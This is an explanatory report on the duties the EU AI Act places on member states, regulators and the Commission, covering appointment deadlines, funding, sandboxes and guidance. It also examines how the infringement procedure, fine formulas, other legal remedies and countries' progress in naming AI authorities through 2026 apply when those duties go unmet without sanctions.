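# Do duties imposed on regulators get met without sanctions?

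## What duties do AI laws place on governments and regulators?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others that the European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit. The law also binds governments. To oversee companies, the 27 member states, their regulators and the Commission must between them appoint authorities, fund them, set up test programmes and publish guidance. Public bodies elsewhere have similar duties. Federal agencies in the United States, for instance, must publish lists of the AI they use.

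Article 99 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *Chapter XII* on the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets maximum fines for companies that break it. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a forbidden use of AI; €15 million or 3% for a list of other breaches; and €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators false or misleading information. The Act sets no penalty for a government that never appoints the authority that would impose those fines, though the Commission can take it to court through the infringement procedure, its general tool against member states that break EU law.

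A national regulator can fine a firm only once the state has set up the regulator and passed rules on penalties. Both are duties without a penalty, meaning that the law that creates them sets no fine or other penalty for a public body that breaches them. Many states were late. In June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu found that only nine of the 27 EU member states had clearly named their authorities. The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

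### Who supervises whom

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, writes guidance on the AI Act and monitors how the member states carry it out. It is also a regulator, through its AI Office. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

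Most other supervision falls to the member states. Each needs two types of national competent authority, though one body may do both jobs. The market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market, and it can demand documents, evaluate systems, order corrections and impose fines. The notifying authority approves and monitors the private testers, known as "notified bodies", that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. It does not test systems itself. One market surveillance authority in each country is also the single point of contact. *Single Point of Contact*, by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, describes this role as the central address for the AI Office and other countries' authorities.

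The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result to achieve, and each state must first write it into national law, a step called transposition. On 27 April 2016, the EU adopted both the GDPR, its data protection regulation, and a companion directive on how police and prosecutors handle personal data.

The difference between an EU regulation and a directive is large for companies but smaller than it looks for governments. The AI Act's bans bind a firm in Lisbon whether or not the Portuguese parliament acts. But governments still have to hire inspectors, and a state will often need its own law to name an authority, give it powers and set the fines. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a letter from Director-General Roberto Viola, reminded all 27 governments of these tasks. In practice,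 this part of the regulation works much as a directive does, because little happens until the national government acts.

### Six kinds of duty

Public bodies have six kinds of duties: to appoint, to fund, to build, to guide, to report and to handle cases. The table below is a selection, because Simone Mohrs and Kai Zenner's list of the member states' duties alone, hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is five pages long. The table uses the dates in the original 2024 law, but lawmakers have since moved the sandbox deadline by a year.

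| Kind | Article | Who owes it | What they owe | Original date | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint | 70(1) | Member state | At least one notifying and one market surveillance authority | 2 August 2025 | Precise |
| Appoint | 28(1) | Member state | At least one notifying authority | 2 August 2025 | Precise |
| Appoint | 70(2) | Member state | A single point of contact, and public contact details | 2 August 2025 | Precise |
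| Appoint | 77(2) | Member state | A public list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 | Precise |
| Fund | 70(3) | Member state | "Adequate" money, staff and equipment; a "sufficient" number of experts | None; yearly review | Vague |
| Fund | 28(7) | Notifying authority | An "adequate number of competent personnel" | None | Vague |
| Build | 57(1) | Member state | At least one regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | Precise |
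| Guide | 6(5) | Commission | Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Precise |
| Guide | 73(7) | Commission | Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Precise |
| Guide | 56(9) | AI Office | "Necessary steps" to have codes of practice ready | 2 May 2025 | Precise date, vague task |
| Report | 70(6) | Member state | A report on the authorities' money and staff, and whether these are adequate | 2 August 2025, then every two years | Precise date, vague yardstick |
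| Report | 99(2) | Member state | Notice to the Commission of its rules on penalties | 2 August 2025 | Precise |
| Handle cases | 73(8) | Market surveillance authority | "Appropriate measures" after an incident report | Seven days from the report | Precise date, vague task |
| Handle cases | 77(3) | Market surveillance authority | Technical tests of a system at the request of a rights body | "Within a reasonable time" | Vague |

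The most important duty in the table, appointing authorities, has no date of its own. In the European Commission's *Article 70*, the words "by 2 August 2025" apply to the contact details and the first report on resources. The deadline for appointing authorities is the day on which that chapter of the Act began to apply. The deadlines for the notifying authority in the European Commission's *Article 28* and for the penalty rules also come from when those provisions began to apply. The date seems uncontroversial, since Viola gave it to the governments for both the authorities and the penalty rules, and Marcelin gives it for the authorities.

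A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm develops and tests an AI system with a regulator's guidance before sale. Under Article 57 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter VI*), the firm and the authority agree a plan, the authority advises on what the law requires, and at the end it writes an exit report that the firm can use to show compliance. Countries can meet their duty to provide a sandbox more easily by running one jointly or by joining an existing one that gives them equivalent national coverage.

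Parts of the Act are hard to apply without guidance. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a company whose product does one of the listed sensitive jobs may conclude for itself that the product is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must document its reasoning and register the system. The guidelines, which list examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, give companies and regulators a shared basis for judging whether that conclusion was right.

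The codes of practice spell out how makers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations. If no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allowed the Commission to set common rules itself. No other duty in the table has a fallback like this.

Regulators' case-handling duties apply only when a case arises. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, which then has seven days to act and must inform the Commission immediately. The authority's measures may include a recall, a withdrawal from the market or a ban on sales, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Article 77* sets no deadline for its tests, which help bodies that protect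 fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, when a company's documents do not settle whether its system discriminates. Under the 2026 amendment, when national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system under its exclusive supervision, it has four months to tell them whether it will.

### Dates for some duties, adjectives for others

The lawmakers mostly set dates for things an outsider can see, such as a name, a list, a guideline or a working sandbox. For money, staff and the quality of the work, they used adjectives such as "sufficient". Article 70(3) lists what the regulators' experts must understand (AI technologies, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, existing standards and law) but doesn't specify how many experts there should be. Three people might cover that list between them, and the wording leaves open whether three would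 be "sufficient" for a country of 80 million.

There is a case for not fixing a level of resources, since a number that suits Germany would be far too high for Malta, and in 2024 nobody knew how much work the Act would create. But without a number, nobody outside the government can easily show a breach. Each state reviews its own needs every year and judges in its report to the Commission whether its resources are adequate. The Commission passes the report to the European AI Board for discussion and "possible recommendations". The Board is made up of one representative per member state, so the governments that set the budgets also appoint the people who comment on them.

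The annex to Viola's letter shows the same imbalance between appointments and resources. The Commission asked a series of numbered questions about appointments, including the name of the legal act and a link to its publication. It asked for only one report on resources, with an assessment of whether they were adequate, and suggested no figure to measure them against.

### Fines on public bodies

Article 99(8) of the Act tells each member state to decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. But Article 99 punishes breaches only by notified bodies and "operators", meaning the makers, importers, distributors and users of AI systems. A ministry that uses software to rank welfare applicants is an operator, and if it ignores the rules for doing so, its country may let a regulator fine it. Article 99 sets no fine, however, for a ministry that is responsible for the market surveillance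 authority and gives it no staff.

The other provision covers the EU's own institutions. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees those institutions, may fine them up to €1.5 million for a forbidden use of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. The lower tier covers non-compliance "of the AI system", so the Commission could be fined for using an unlawful recruitment tool but probably not for publishing its guidelines late. Any fine would go into the EU's general budget, which also funds the institutions.

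### On time, on paper, in substance

A public body can meet a duty on time, on paper or in substance. It meets the duty on time if it keeps the deadline, on paper if the required authority, document or programme exists, and in substance if that authority, document or programme does its job. The calendar and the official journal are usually enough to check the first two. Checking the third requires budgets, staff lists and case files, and some judgement about what the job is.

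A duty can pass either test and fail the other. A guideline that appears eight months late misses its deadline but may still be clear and useful enough to pass on substance. The funding duties have no fixed deadline, so they have to be judged almost entirely on substance, where the law offers the least guidance. A single line in a national budget may be enough to pass.

A government can appoint an authority on time and still leave it unable to do the work the Act requires, as an invented case shows. In July 2025 the parliament of a small country names its telecoms regulator as market surveillance authority. The government notifies the Commission before the deadline and publishes an email address, but it does not increase the regulator's budget, so the regulator gives the work to two lawyers who also handle radio licences. In August 2027 the government reports to the Commission that the authority's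 resources are adequate. In 2028 a company reports that its software for sorting emergency calls put a cardiac arrest at the back of the queue and that the caller died. The authority has seven days to act, but neither lawyer can follow the technical file and the regulator has no engineer who knows machine learning. On the seventh day it sends the company a letter confirming receipt, and the software stays in use.

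## What can be done when a public body misses a legal duty?

The AI Act gives nobody the power to fine the invented country for leaving its AI oversight to two radio lawyers, so any attempt to force a government to do better has to rely on other law. The main remedy is the infringement procedure in Articles 258 and 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the European Commission take a member state to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and in some cases ask it to impose a financial penalty.

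### The infringement procedure, step by step

The European Commission usually begins with informal talks, asking the government to explain or correct the problem. Its policy is to prevent breaches through everyday cooperation and go to court only as a last resort (European Commission, *Enforcing EU law for a Europe that delivers*, 2022). These talks had a 76% success rate in 2025, according to Eunews (2026).

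If talks fail, or if the breach is serious and the evidence good, the Commission sends a letter of formal notice describing the suspected breach, and the government normally has two months to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the Commission, it can send a reasoned opinion, which explains why it thinks the state has broken EU law and sets a deadline for compliance, usually another two months. The Court of Justice of the EU later judges the breach by how things stood on that deadline (*Commission v Ireland*, 2025), so a government that appoints its regulator a week after the deadline has still broken the law. Domestic difficulties are no defence. In the same case, the Court rejected Ireland's argument that it had needed time to consult employers and unions.

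Once the deadline has passed, the Commission may refer the case to the Court, but few cases get that far. Two thirds end after the letter of formal notice and about 95% end before referral, according to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). In 2025 the Commission opened 552 cases and referred 71 cases to the Court, asking for payments in 20 of them. The cases it closed that year had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five years.

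The first judgment normally only declares that the state has broken EU law, and the state itself must remedy the breach. The European Commission (2022) told a complainant that the Court cannot strike down the national rule, make an authority answer an individual or award that person damages.

If a member state doesn't comply with the first judgment, the Commission can bring a second case, which the Court of Justice of the EU, in *Judicial activities*, calls an action for "twofold failure to fulfil obligations". The second procedure is formally shorter, because the Commission needs to send only a letter of formal notice before it returns to court. According to the European Commission's *Financial sanctions*, it must then always propose a payment. The Court may order a lump sum for the time the breach has already lasted, a daily penalty from the second judgment until the state complies, or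 both.

Italy's failure to treat the waste water of several towns shows how long enforcement can take. The Court of Justice of the EU first ruled against Italy in April 2014. The Commission sent its second-round letter in May 2018 and went back to court in August 2023. In March 2025, in *Commission v Italy* (2025), the Court ordered Italy to pay a lump sum of €10 million, plus €13.7 million for every further six months of delay, with a reduction for progress.

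The money goes to the EU budget. If a state refuses to pay, the Commission can deduct the debt from EU money due to that state. It recovered about €320 million from Poland this way, according to the Court of Justice of the EU.

### The Commission can decide not to act

None of these steps is automatic. Under Article 258, the Commission "may" bring a case, and the Court has long read this as a free choice. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a Belgian banana trader tried to sue the Commission for not opening a case against France. The Court rejected the claim because the Commission had no duty to open a case. Anyone can complain to the Commission about a government, but a complainant cannot force the Commission to go to court.

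This freedom lets the Commission concentrate on the most serious breaches, and informal talks with a government may produce a new regulator sooner than a lawsuit would. But it also means that a government can miss a clear legal deadline for years without receiving a formal notice. An EU regulation, the same type of law as the AI Act, required Portugal to have a system for cross-checking fisheries data by December 2013. The Commission sent its first letter of formal notice about it in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026).

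The European Commission has kept the same freedom over AI authorities. If a state fails to name one in time, the Commission "may" open a case, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

Another member state can also sue under Article 259, after giving the Commission three months to respond to its complaint. Governments rarely do this, because many are behind on their own obligations and a government that sues another may soon need the other's vote.

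### Why a fine under the AI Act takes two judgments

Article 260(3) of the treaty lets the Commission ask for a lump sum or a daily penalty in the first case against a state, but only if the state has failed to notify the measures that write a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation, so this faster route doesn't apply to it. Under Article 260(3), the Court can't order more than the Commission has proposed. In a second case under Article 260(2), the Court can go higher, and the European Commission notes that the Court has done so in recent years.

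The shortcut worked as intended in the Irish case. Ireland should have written a directive on work-life balance into national law by August 2022 but did not finish until March 2024, five weeks after the Commission went to court. Because Ireland had now complied, the Commission dropped its request for a daily penalty, but it still asked for a lump sum of €1.9 million. The Court agreed that a lump sum was justified.

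Because the AI Act is a regulation, the Commission has to win a second case before the Court can fine a state that ignores the first judgment. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation on online platforms, which also required every government to set up a national supervisor. In May 2025 the Commission announced that it was taking Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court over it (Kroet, 2025, *European Commission sues five countries for not applying digital platform rules*). The case against Spain reached the Court that December. Spain did not dispute that its supervisor lacked the required powers and penalty rules, yet the Commission asked only for a declaration and its legal costs (Official Journal of the EU, 2026, *Case C-841/25*).

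The one exception is that, while a case is pending, the Court can issue an interim order to prevent serious and irreparable harm and attach a daily penalty to it. Poland came to owe €320 million this way after it failed to carry out an order about the discipline of judges. A case about a late AI authority would probably not be urgent enough for such an order.

### What a fine would cost

The Commission calculates the amounts it proposes with two formulas:

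Daily penalty = €3,560 × seriousness × duration × country factor

Lump sum = €1,190 × seriousness × country factor × number of days

These flat amounts come from the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026). The seriousness factor runs from 1 to 20, and the duration factor rises by 0.1 a month from 1 to 3. The country factor is the state's GDP divided by the average GDP of the member states, which is 6.49 for Germany and 0.03 for Malta. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions proposed by the Commission* (2025) explains that population also counted until 2024, when the Court held that a large population doesn't necessarily mean a greater ability to pay. Each country also has a minimum lump sum, €21.57 million for Germany and €100,000 for Malta, which applies if the formula gives less.

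An imagined country with a factor of 0.5, close to Czechia's 0.48, should have appointed its market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025 but does so on 2 February 2027, 18 months late. When Spain missed the Digital Services Act's deadline, the Commission sent it a letter after about five months and a reasoned opinion after ten, and took it to court after 22. At that pace, the imagined country would get its letter in January 2026 and its reasoned opinion in June 2026, and would appoint the authority four months before the Commission was ready to sue. The Commission would very probably close the file, and the country would pay nothing.

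Even if the Commission had acted faster, it could not have obtained money for those 18 months. If the Court had ruled in January 2027, it would have declared a breach, and the country would have complied a month later.

The result would be different if the AI Act were a directive and the Commission had gone to court before the country acted. The Commission always sets seriousness at 10 for a complete failure to notify, so the daily amount would be €1,190 × 10 × 0.5, or €5,950. Over the 548 days of delay, counted as in the Irish case, the total would be about €3.26 million, roughly twice the country's minimum lump sum.

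Under the AI Act as it stands, the country would owe money only if it ignored a first judgment. If the Commission decided to return to court 18 months after that judgment, and the second judgment came 18 months later, the lump sum for the three years between the judgments would be €5,950 × 1,096 days, or about €6.5 million, with seriousness again at 10. The daily penalty would be €3,560 × 10 × 1.8 × 0.5, or €32,040 a day, which is about €11.7 million a year until the authority exists. The time before the first judgment adds nothing to either sum. Leirimaa (2023), in *Komission tiedonanto*, a memo from Finland's foreign ministry, explains that the days in a second case run from the first judgment and not from the missed deadline.

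For Malta, the same daily penalty would be about €1,900, or €700,000 a year. The Commission's method requires a payment larger than the state's gain from the breach, but a very small state that saved the running costs of a regulator might come close to breaking even. These figures don't show whether payments change what governments do.

These figures are only proposals. The Commission asked the Court to order Italy to pay €13,640 for each day since the first judgment, about €54.6 million before reductions for progress, plus a daily penalty of €122,760. The Court set lower amounts, €10 million and €75,000 a day, partly because Italy had cooperated and invested heavily. In April 2026 the Commission announced that it would calculate its proposals more strictly, which would raise the amounts.

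### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

The Commission cannot bring an infringement case against itself. When an EU institution misses a duty, the remedy is an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. Member states and other EU institutions can bring one after formally calling on the institution to act and waiting two months. Companies and individuals can sue only if the institution owed them a specific legal act, not a recommendation or opinion.

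Sweden won a case against the European Commission for missing a legal deadline. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect killers, required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission delayed, citing criticism of its draft and the need to assess the economic impact. Sweden sued in July 2014, with support from several other governments, the European Parliament and the Council. On 16 December 2015, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, held in *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14) that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty. The court found that the regulation did not require an impact assessment, and that an assessment would not have excused missing the deadline.

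The Commission had to pay only Sweden's legal costs. It adopted the criteria on 4 September 2017, more than 20 months after losing and almost four years after the deadline, and they began to apply in June 2018. An institution that loses must comply with the judgment, but Article 260 lets the Court impose financial penalties for not complying only on member states. Someone who suffers loss because an institution broke the law can claim damages from the EU, though the conditions are strict.

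A government or the European Parliament could probably sue in the same way over late guidelines under the AI Act, which have a precise deadline, as the hormone criteria did. A company waiting to learn whether its product is high-risk probably could not sue, because guidelines are not binding.

### National courts, ombudsmen and auditors

The Court of Justice is out of reach for most people, so they have to turn to national or local bodies. Few of these routes lead to a payment.

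| Route | Who can start it | What it yields | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit against an idle data protection authority | A person whose complaint the authority has ignored | An order to deal with the complaint | The authority, usually only legal costs |
| Judicial review | Anyone whom national law allows to sue, often including campaign groups | A ruling that the body broke the law, sometimes an order to act | The public body or the state |
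| State liability | A person or firm that has suffered a loss | Damages | The state |
| Ombudsman | Usually any citizen or resident | A finding and a recommendation | Nobody |
| Audit office | The auditors themselves | A public report | Nobody |

Article 78(2) of the GDPR gives people a right to sue if a data protection authority does not handle their complaint or does not update them on it within three months. The privacy group noyb used this right in 2022 to sue the Swedish authority for not acting on its January 2019 complaint about the music service Spotify. The authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, in June 2023. Such a suit can get an authority to act on one complaint, but it cannot give the authority more staff. It also does not guarantee a penalty for the company, because the Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach need not always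 impose a fine or other measure.

The AI Act has no matching right. Under Article 85 anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, and the authority must take the complaint into account. If it does not respond, the person has only the remedies available under national law.

National law usually offers judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. American courts have comparable powers over federal agencies. In Britain, the environmental law group ClientEarth sued the government over plans that EU law required for reducing air pollution. In April 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the government to produce new plans by the end of the year. The government met the deadline, but the High Court found the new plan unlawful in November 2016 and found fault with its replacement in February 2018. A court can make a public body produce a plan fairly quickly,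 but it may take several cases to get a plan that meets the legal duty.

Some courts can also fine a public body that disobeys them, but the money may stay within the government's budget. A court ordered Bavaria to plan for diesel bans in Munich and fined it €4,000 when it refused. The state paid by moving the money from one line of its own budget to another. The German court then asked the Court of Justice whether it could jail the officials responsible. In December 2019, the Court of Justice ruled that the German court could do so only if national law gave a clear and foreseeable basis for detention.

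State liability is the only national route that can cost a government large sums. It goes back to *Francovich* (1991). Italy had not set up the wage guarantee that a directive required, so workers lost wages when their employer went bankrupt. The Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for such losses. Later cases settled that the rule must be meant to give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and the breach must have directly caused the loss. National courts award the damages.

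The family of the caller who died in the invented case would struggle with the first condition. In *Paul* (2004), savers at a failed German bank sued the state over lax supervision, and the Court held that EU banking law gave them no right to have the regulator supervise in their interest. The family could answer that the AI Act expressly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. They would also have to show that a properly staffed authority would have stopped the software in time, which is hard to prove when the authority never had an engineer.

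Ombudsmen and auditors are cheaper to involve, and they can examine both how well a body works and whether it has obeyed the law. In 2024 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for taking more than a year on average to prepare decisions on dangerous chemicals that were due within three months. That year the European Court of Auditors reported that closing infringement cases still took too long. Neither can issue binding orders. National ombudsmen and auditors differ in their powers, but a parliament or newspaper can use their findings.

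### What "without sanctions" means in law

Even when a duty carries no penalty, a court can declare that a state has breached it. The state must then put the breach right, but it is not punished for the original failure. By contrast, a regulator can fine a company for using a forbidden AI system, even if the company stops the next day. Outside the rules on directives, the Court can generally make a state pay only for disobeying a judgment, and only for the time since that judgment. It cannot order the Commission to make such a payment. The legal scholars Bogojevic and Petit argue that EU law subjects firms to stricter deterrence than states and that this difference may need rethinking, though they accept that firms and states respond differently to incentives.

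When a state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers. The minister who left the post unfilled may have moved on years earlier, and the regulator may have had no say in the matter.

The duty to fund regulators has the weakest protection, because the Commission has to prove the breach in an infringement case. It can prove that an authority is missing by showing that the deadline has passed and its list has no entry. But the Act sets no staffing figure, so the Commission would struggle to prove that two lawyers and no engineer are too few.

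## Have EU countries appointed their AI authorities?

Most EU countries missed Article 70's deadline of 2 August 2025. By mid-June 2026, nine had named both types of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that runs artificialintelligenceact.eu. It listed another twelve under "partial clarity" because they had only a bill, an announcement or one of the two types of authority. The other six had appointed nobody. Germany completed its appointments in late July 2026, bringing the total to at least ten.

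### The reminder and the deadline

The European Commission seems to have expected delays. On 26 June 2025, just over five weeks before the 2 August deadline, it emailed Viola's letter to the member states' missions in Brussels under the subject line "Courtesy reminder about upcoming obligations under the AI Act". Estonia's mission forwarded it to the ministry in Tallinn with a short note giving the deadline. A year later Estonia was one of the six countries without an authority.

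In the annex, the European Commission asked for a full list of authorities, the powers each one had under national law, and the reasons for any departure from the Act's default choices. It also asked how each notifying authority would avoid conflicts of interest with the private testers it approves. It told governments with unfinished laws to list the steps taken, the steps remaining, the expected date of adoption, and anything in national politics that might delay it, so a government could answer the letter in full without having appointed anyone.

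Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, checked public sources in all 27 countries on 23 July 2025, ten days before the deadline. Only Denmark and Lithuania had completed their appointments in law. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Romania had bills in parliament, and the other 21 countries had not yet introduced one. Thirteen governments had not said which authorities they would choose.

That figure of two may be slightly low, since Pinto could see only what governments had published. Cyprus had named its authority and was one of the first countries to notify the Commission, although Pinto found no Cypriot law. In Malta, two regulators described their new roles on their websites before any formal appointment became public. Even counting both countries, no more than four were ready on the day.

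Progress after the deadline was slow. In September 2025 the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) found seven countries on the Commission's public list of single points of contact. When Marcelin checked the same list in March 2026, it had eight, with Italy the only addition.

### Why the counts differ

To appoint an authority, a government usually announces its choice, publishes a draft law, gets the law through parliament and notifies the Commission. People who count appointments use different steps as the cutoff. The research firm Cullen International (2026) counted countries with a national AI law in place and found three among the 19 it surveyed.

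| Date | Counted by | What a country needed in order to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pinto | A completed appointment in national law | 2 of 27 |
| September 2025 | Technology's Legal Edge | A contact point on the Commission's list | 7 of 27 |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | A contact point on the Commission's list | 8 of 27 |
| April 2026 | Cullen International | A national AI law in place | 3 of 19 |
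| June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Both types of authority appointed | 9 of 27 |

Cullen International's figure leaves out Ireland, which appointed its authorities by ministerial order and so had no national AI law to count. Spain is also hard to classify. It set up a dedicated AI supervision agency in 2023, before the AI Act became law, but in June 2026 only a draft bill provided for its notifying authority. The Future of Life Institute therefore gave Spain the same label as Portugal, where a minister had announced one authority and nobody had named the other.

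The European Commission's list is a poor guide to which countries have finished appointing their AI authorities. In spring 2026, it marked three of its eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. It had no entries for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, all of which the Future of Life Institute rated as complete. It also named a contact point for Latvia, where the institute found only a government report recommending one. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, attributes the missing entries to a normal delay while the Commission processes formal notifications. That may be right for Finland, whose law took effect in January 2026, but it seems less likely for Denmark, whose law had been in force for eight months.

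By contrast, the law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that member states did comply with the whole duty. Every country already has regulators for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act makes those regulators responsible for the AI inside the products. On this view, the Regional Inspectorate for Economic Activities in Madeira is an AI regulator. CMS has a point about products, where the Act does use existing regulators by default. But the Act sets no such default for software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, so a company can't use the list of 2,000 to find out who supervises its recruitment tool. The Act also still requires each country to name a notifying authority and a contact point.

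Cabas Arráiz's survey from September 2026 is more recent than the Future of Life Institute's count, but it does not show how many countries have met the duty. It covers 72 bodies in 30 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which are outside the EU. It assigns a supervision model to all but about two of the 30. France and Sweden are each assigned one, though both had only proposals in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's test, that a country must have appointed both types of authority, is closest to the wording of Article 70, but the Danish case below shows a weakness in it.

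### Ireland, Italy, Germany and Denmark

Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in mid-September 2025, about six weeks late. According to Euronews' *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (2025), the government presented Ireland as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules. The 15 did not include a central regulator. The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment served as the single point of contact until a new National AI Office, planned for August 2026, could take over.

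Italy needed an act of parliament to appoint its authorities, and the act took effect on 10 October 2025, ten weeks late. The act made the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. Italy was the only one of the EU's five most populous countries to finish its appointments before the summer of 2026. The other eight countries on the Future of Life Institute's list have fewer than 11 million inhabitants each.

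Germany appointed its AI authority almost exactly a year late. Its ministries drafted a bill before the federal election of early 2025, but the new cabinet did not adopt one until 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline. By then, German regulators and consumer groups had for months been pressing the government, according to Çelebi's *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (2025). The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, debated the bill on 11 June 2026, and ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported its adoption the next morning. The upper house then let it through. The law made the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecoms and energy networks, the central AI supervisor. According to Schäfer's *Bundesnetzagentur*, it came into force on 29 July, four days before the Act's transparency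 rules began to apply.

Denmark appears to be a good example of compliance. Its Law No. 467 took effect on the day of the deadline. Under this law, the Agency for Digital Government is Denmark's single point of contact, acts as notifying authority and coordinates market surveillance, a task it shares with the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration. The Future of Life Institute rates Denmark as "clear".

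*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a report by the news agency Ritzau published in the newspaper B.T. on 6 August 2026, describes a gap in Danish supervision. The transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine and require labels on deepfakes, had started to apply four days earlier. The ministry for digital affairs told Ritzau that it was still working on naming the supervisors. The previous government had put forward a bill to set up Danish supervision, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

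The ministry's answer makes sense if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act already in force and left the transparency rules to the second bill. In that case, Denmark formally met Article 70 on time but still had nobody to enforce the transparency rules a year later. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who spots an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business federation Dansk Industri objected that companies cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year.

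Other countries rated "clear" may have gaps like Denmark's. The Act takes effect in stages, so a government that named its authorities in 2025 may have to give them further powers as later rules begin to apply. The Future of Life Institute's ratings record whether a country has appointed its authorities, and a country can be rated "clear" while some of the rules have no supervisor.

### Why governments were late

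Pinto, an outside researcher, says the delays arose because ministries and regulators disagreed over who should get which powers, parliaments were slow, and elections interrupted the work. Governments have said little in public about the causes, and the Danish ministry's remark about the lapsed bill is one of the few official explanations.

France is Pinto's example of a dispute over powers. The process reportedly dragged on for months because officials could not agree on how to divide the work among regulators. In June 2026 France still had only a proposal, under which its competition, consumer affairs and fraud control directorate would coordinate the other authorities. Such disputes can arise because AI is used in banks, hospitals, schools and lifts, and each sector already has a regulator with a claim to supervise it. A Dutch draft law spreads the work over ten authorities, and a Latvian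 report suggests 12 to 14.

Appointing a single regulator can speed up the process. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications and was among the first to finish. But Ireland had 15 authorities to coordinate and still finished within weeks, so the number of bodies can't be the whole explanation. The type of legal act probably matters too. Ireland used a statutory instrument, which a minister can sign, and Hungary used a government decree, so neither needed parliament to vote on a new law. Luxembourg's government instead introduced a bill in parliament in December 2024, eight months before the deadline, and it was still a draft in June 2026.

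Elections caused less of the delay than they seem to have. Germany's early election in 2025 held up its bill, but the new cabinet then took until the following February to adopt one. Denmark's first law was in force well before its election. The election stopped its second bill, but the government would probably have avoided this by introducing the bill a few months earlier.

### The list that every country delivered

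Countries had an earlier and much easier duty under Article 77 of the AI Act, which required them to list their bodies that protect fundamental rights by 2 November 2024. All 27 have now done so, including the six that had appointed no AI authority as of June 2026.

At most 25 of the 27 EU countries named their authorities on time. Pinto cites a Euronews report that Italy and Hungary had still not named theirs in May 2025, six months after the deadline. Italy had still not done so by 2 August 2025, which made it at least nine months late. The exact number that met the deadline is unclear, because the Commission keeps updating its consolidated list as countries add and change entries.

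Governments still did far better on Article 77 than on Article 70. Six months after the Article 77 deadline, only Italy and Hungary appear to have been missing. Seven months after the Article 70 deadline, the Commission could list contact points for just eight countries.

Article 77 is easier and cheaper to comply with, which explains much of the difference. As Pinto points out, it does not require any new bodies. The equality regulator already enforces equality law, and the AI Act itself gives it the right to see a company's documents. The government has to agree on a list of names, publish it online and notify the Commission and the other member states. It does not have to draft penalty rules, hire inspectors or decide which of several regulators will get new powers over industry.

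The duty also doesn't set a length for the list, so a country can meet it on paper by naming one body. CMS counted 208 bodies across the EU, with one each in Hungary and Latvia and 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

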